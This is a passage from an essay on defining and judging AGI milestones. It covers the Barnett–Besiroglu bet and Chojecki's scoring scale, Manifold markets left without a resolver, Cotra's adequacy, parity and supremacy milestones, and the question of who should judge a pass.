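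The terms for the robot were unusually precise. It had to take less than 120 percent of the average human time and make errors in fewer than 1 percent of full tests. Anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish in an ordinary setting counted as an error. To show an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a robot would need 299 full tests without an error. Its movements couldn't be programmed in advance, and videos that didn't report malfunctions wouldn't count. The general models that mostly failed to load a simulated dishwasher are far from that standard.

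Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December of that year, about two years before the deadline. Barnett wrote that making the bet had been "really bad in hindsight", even for someone who expected AGI to take a long time. He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, a set of competition problems, and downloaded it only after an AI had made a breakthrough on it. He estimated that about 80 percent of the problems were routine. He had also missed that programs could pass all the tests in APPS without being correct. Of the seven events, he still thought they had been right only about the dishwashing robot.

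Their mistake is a good reason to look at the actual tasks before setting a pass mark. The physical chore may have held up best because everyone knows what it involves and its terms specified both an error rate and a speed.

### A scale with an optional body

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) borrows its form from the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by how much energy they use. Its levels run from fixed automation at AAI-0 to full AGI at AAI-4, and it scores systems on ten axes, including planning, memory and embodiment. A weighted geometric mean combines the scores, so a zero on any included axis makes the total zero.

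The embodiment score is calculated as

(*AR* × *SS* × *S2R*)^(1/3),

before a final rescaling against reference values. *AR* is the share of real-world attempts that succeed. *S2R* is 1 minus the difference between the success rates in simulation and in reality. *SS* is a safety score that starts at 1 and loses points for each incident per 100 hours: 0.25 for a near miss, 1 for a minor incident, 5 for a major one and 20 for a critical one. It can't go below zero, and a single critical incident sets it to zero.

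Suppose a robot dog completes 90 percent of real errands and 95 percent of simulated ones, and has two near misses in 100 hours. Its embodiment score is (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.95)^(1/3), or about 0.75. If it instead bumps into one trash can in those 100 hours, which counts as a minor incident, its safety score is zero and so is its embodiment score. That seems too strict, since plenty of people would fail. The formula also penalizes a robot for doing better in reality than in simulation.

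This strictness may have little effect, because Chojecki's table of default thresholds lists embodiment as optional even for full AGI. AAI-4 does require at least 0.90 for generality and 0.85 for memory. Software without a body gets a weight of zero for embodiment, so a developer whose robot occasionally bumps into things would get a higher total score by leaving the robot out.

The table compares the terms of these commitments.

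| Commitment | Which human | Reliability | Cost and speed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus question | At least some humans can meet each condition | One demonstration for the conversation and the car | No general limit | A demonstration, the developers or a committee |
| Marcus and Brundage | From ordinary adults to the most proficient people | Differs by task | About $1 million and ten person-weeks per task | A panel that both sides accept |
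| Barnett and Besiroglu, robot only | The average person washing up | Errors in under 1% of tests | Under 120% of human time | Public evidence, and its first author if there is a dispute |
| Chojecki, AAI-4 | Professionals | Thresholds on each axis | Competitive with expert teams | The scoring procedure and audits |

### A market that lost its judge

The traders quoted earlier were discussing a series of Manifold markets on whether AGI would arrive before various years. The markets' creator had defined AGI partly as the ability to "learn quickly, and learn from experience", but then deleted the account, so nobody was left to clarify how quickly an AI had to learn to qualify.

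A moderator suggested following another market, which used a demanding Turing test. Several traders on Manifold objected, and some seemed to have bet against AGI because they thought the creator would never accept such a test. The moderator also discussed using a "drop-in remote worker" as the standard, meaning an AI that a firm could employ like a person working from home. One trader thought this standard was too weak, because a system might replace a programmer without being able to learn quickly.

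The moderator admitted to betting heavily against AGI in these markets, and leaned toward the Turing test to avoid looking biased, since it seemed easier to pass. That was honest, but wanting to look impartial is not a good reason to choose a definition.

In November 2025, a moderator tied the 2027 market to a separate one about the year of AGI's arrival. If that market resolves no, so does this one. If it resolves yes, the moderators will "dig into the nitty gritty", which postpones the argument until the most is at stake. Traders put the chance of AGI before 2027 at 3 percent in May 2026. When someone on Manifold asked why the price had fallen earlier, one trader suggested that people had realized the moderators would decide the result and be more conservative than the creator. If so, the price partly reflected how traders expected the moderators to rule.

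### Moving goalposts

People who think AI has already passed the important tests often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which somebody proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, a machine passes it, and people then decide that the test didn't require intelligence. People dismissed chess as tree search, and later the Turing test as "stochastic parrotry".

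Passing a test can also reveal a flaw in it. AI models soon matched professionals on GDPval, the benchmark of office tasks. Epoch AI notes that AI's effects on the economy have remained muted, and concludes that the benchmark doesn't fully reflect real work. That inference is reasonable, but the muted effects could also mean that firms are slow to adopt something that works. APPS is a clearer case, because a test that a wrong program can pass is faulty regardless of who takes it.

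One way to tell a correction from an excuse is to ask whether critics can name something the test was supposed to detect that the successful system still can't do. If a system kept an accounts job for a year but couldn't learn any other job, critics could fairly say that the test had let through a narrow system. If their only objection was that software had done the job, they would be changing the standard after the fact. Critics should also state what result would change their minds next time.

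People can also lower the pass mark. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down". She was responding to a claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, and pointed out that it still couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

### Several named milestones

Cotra tries to avoid the term "artificial general intelligence" and prefers milestones with more specific definitions. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she argues that precision matters most to people who think powerful AI is near, because changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast of the time remaining. In 2023, for example, Barnett's median forecast was about 2025 for AI that scores very highly on college exams and 2047 for AI that radically transforms the human condition.

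Cotra defines three milestones by what would happen to a sector if all the people, or all the AI systems, stopped working:

- *Adequacy*: without people, output falls by less than 100 percent, so machines can keep producing something on their own.
- *Parity*: removing the AI systems would slow progress more than removing the people.
- *Supremacy*: removing the people would increase output.

Today's farms are highly mechanized but not adequate in this sense, because the tractors would not run without people. Computers have reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner only hinders them. Cotra applies each of the three milestones to both AI research and AI production, which includes chips, factories and power plants. She thinks AI research may be close to adequacy, or even past it, but expects supremacy in production to require mastering an extremely diverse range of physical skills.

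She has also made forecasts about a self-sufficient AI population, meaning one that could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. In January she thought one would more likely than not exist within ten years. Her probabilities for 2026, as summarized under another Planned Obsolescence post, were 10 percent for near-full automation of AI research, 5 percent for AI that dominates top human experts, and 2.5 percent for self-sufficient AI. Someone who asked her only for the probability of "AGI" could have received any of these numbers.

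Specific definitions make disagreements easier to understand, though they don't produce agreement. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee said that AI might never become self-sufficient, and both he and Cotra knew what they were disagreeing about.

Nobody can remove all the people from a sector to check Cotra's milestones, and she expects adequacy to be hard to recognize because nobody would hand over research to AI that could barely do it. But a single office could run a small version of the test by sending its human clerks home for a week, then bringing them back and switching off the AI for a week. If the AI alone paid some suppliers correctly, it would have reached adequacy in that office. If the office did worse without the AI than without the clerks, the AI would have reached parity. The manager would need to be ready to step in, and a week would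 not cover the year-end accounts, but the result would be more informative than a single pass or fail.

The same approach would work for the robot dog. Testers could separately report when a system first completed an errand, when it matched an average human operator, and when it matched the best one.

### Who should judge

Developers know their systems best but have the most to gain from a pass, so a developer's claim is a good reason to run a test but a poor substitute for one. The Metaculus question nevertheless accepts a "confident credible statement" from a system's developers that it meets the conditions. Manifold's *Will AGI AI be released after 2027* accepts peer-reviewed papers and credible announcements from major AI companies.

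Expert panels can be more independent, depending on who chooses them. Marcus and Brundage must agree on theirs, which protects both sides. If the Metaculus question goes to a committee, the question's author sits on the committee and picks the other two members. Manifold's *When will a single AI system demonstrate autonomous expert-level performance* requires independent experts who don't know whose work they are judging. Blind judging works well for reports and spreadsheets, but it is hard to hide which colleague is an AI throughout a year-long job.

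Employers could set the pass mark, since they see the work, suffer when it goes wrong, and can compare candidates without a theory of intelligence. The creator of the Manifold market with the rule on cost suggested asking whether bosses hiring for remote jobs generally prefer AI to people, apart from legal or public-relations reasons. But an employer may keep a mediocre clerk because hiring another is a nuisance.

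Betting markets can combine many people's opinions and give them a reason to be careful, but they only predict a verdict. Somebody else still has to decide it, as the abandoned Manifold markets showed.

For the year-long-job test, it seems best to divide the decisions among three groups and give the developer no vote. The employer would decide whether the system kept its job. Outside accountants would compare samples of its work with a human clerk's, without knowing which was which. The organizers would publish the required pass rate, the number of trials and the cost limit before the first day.
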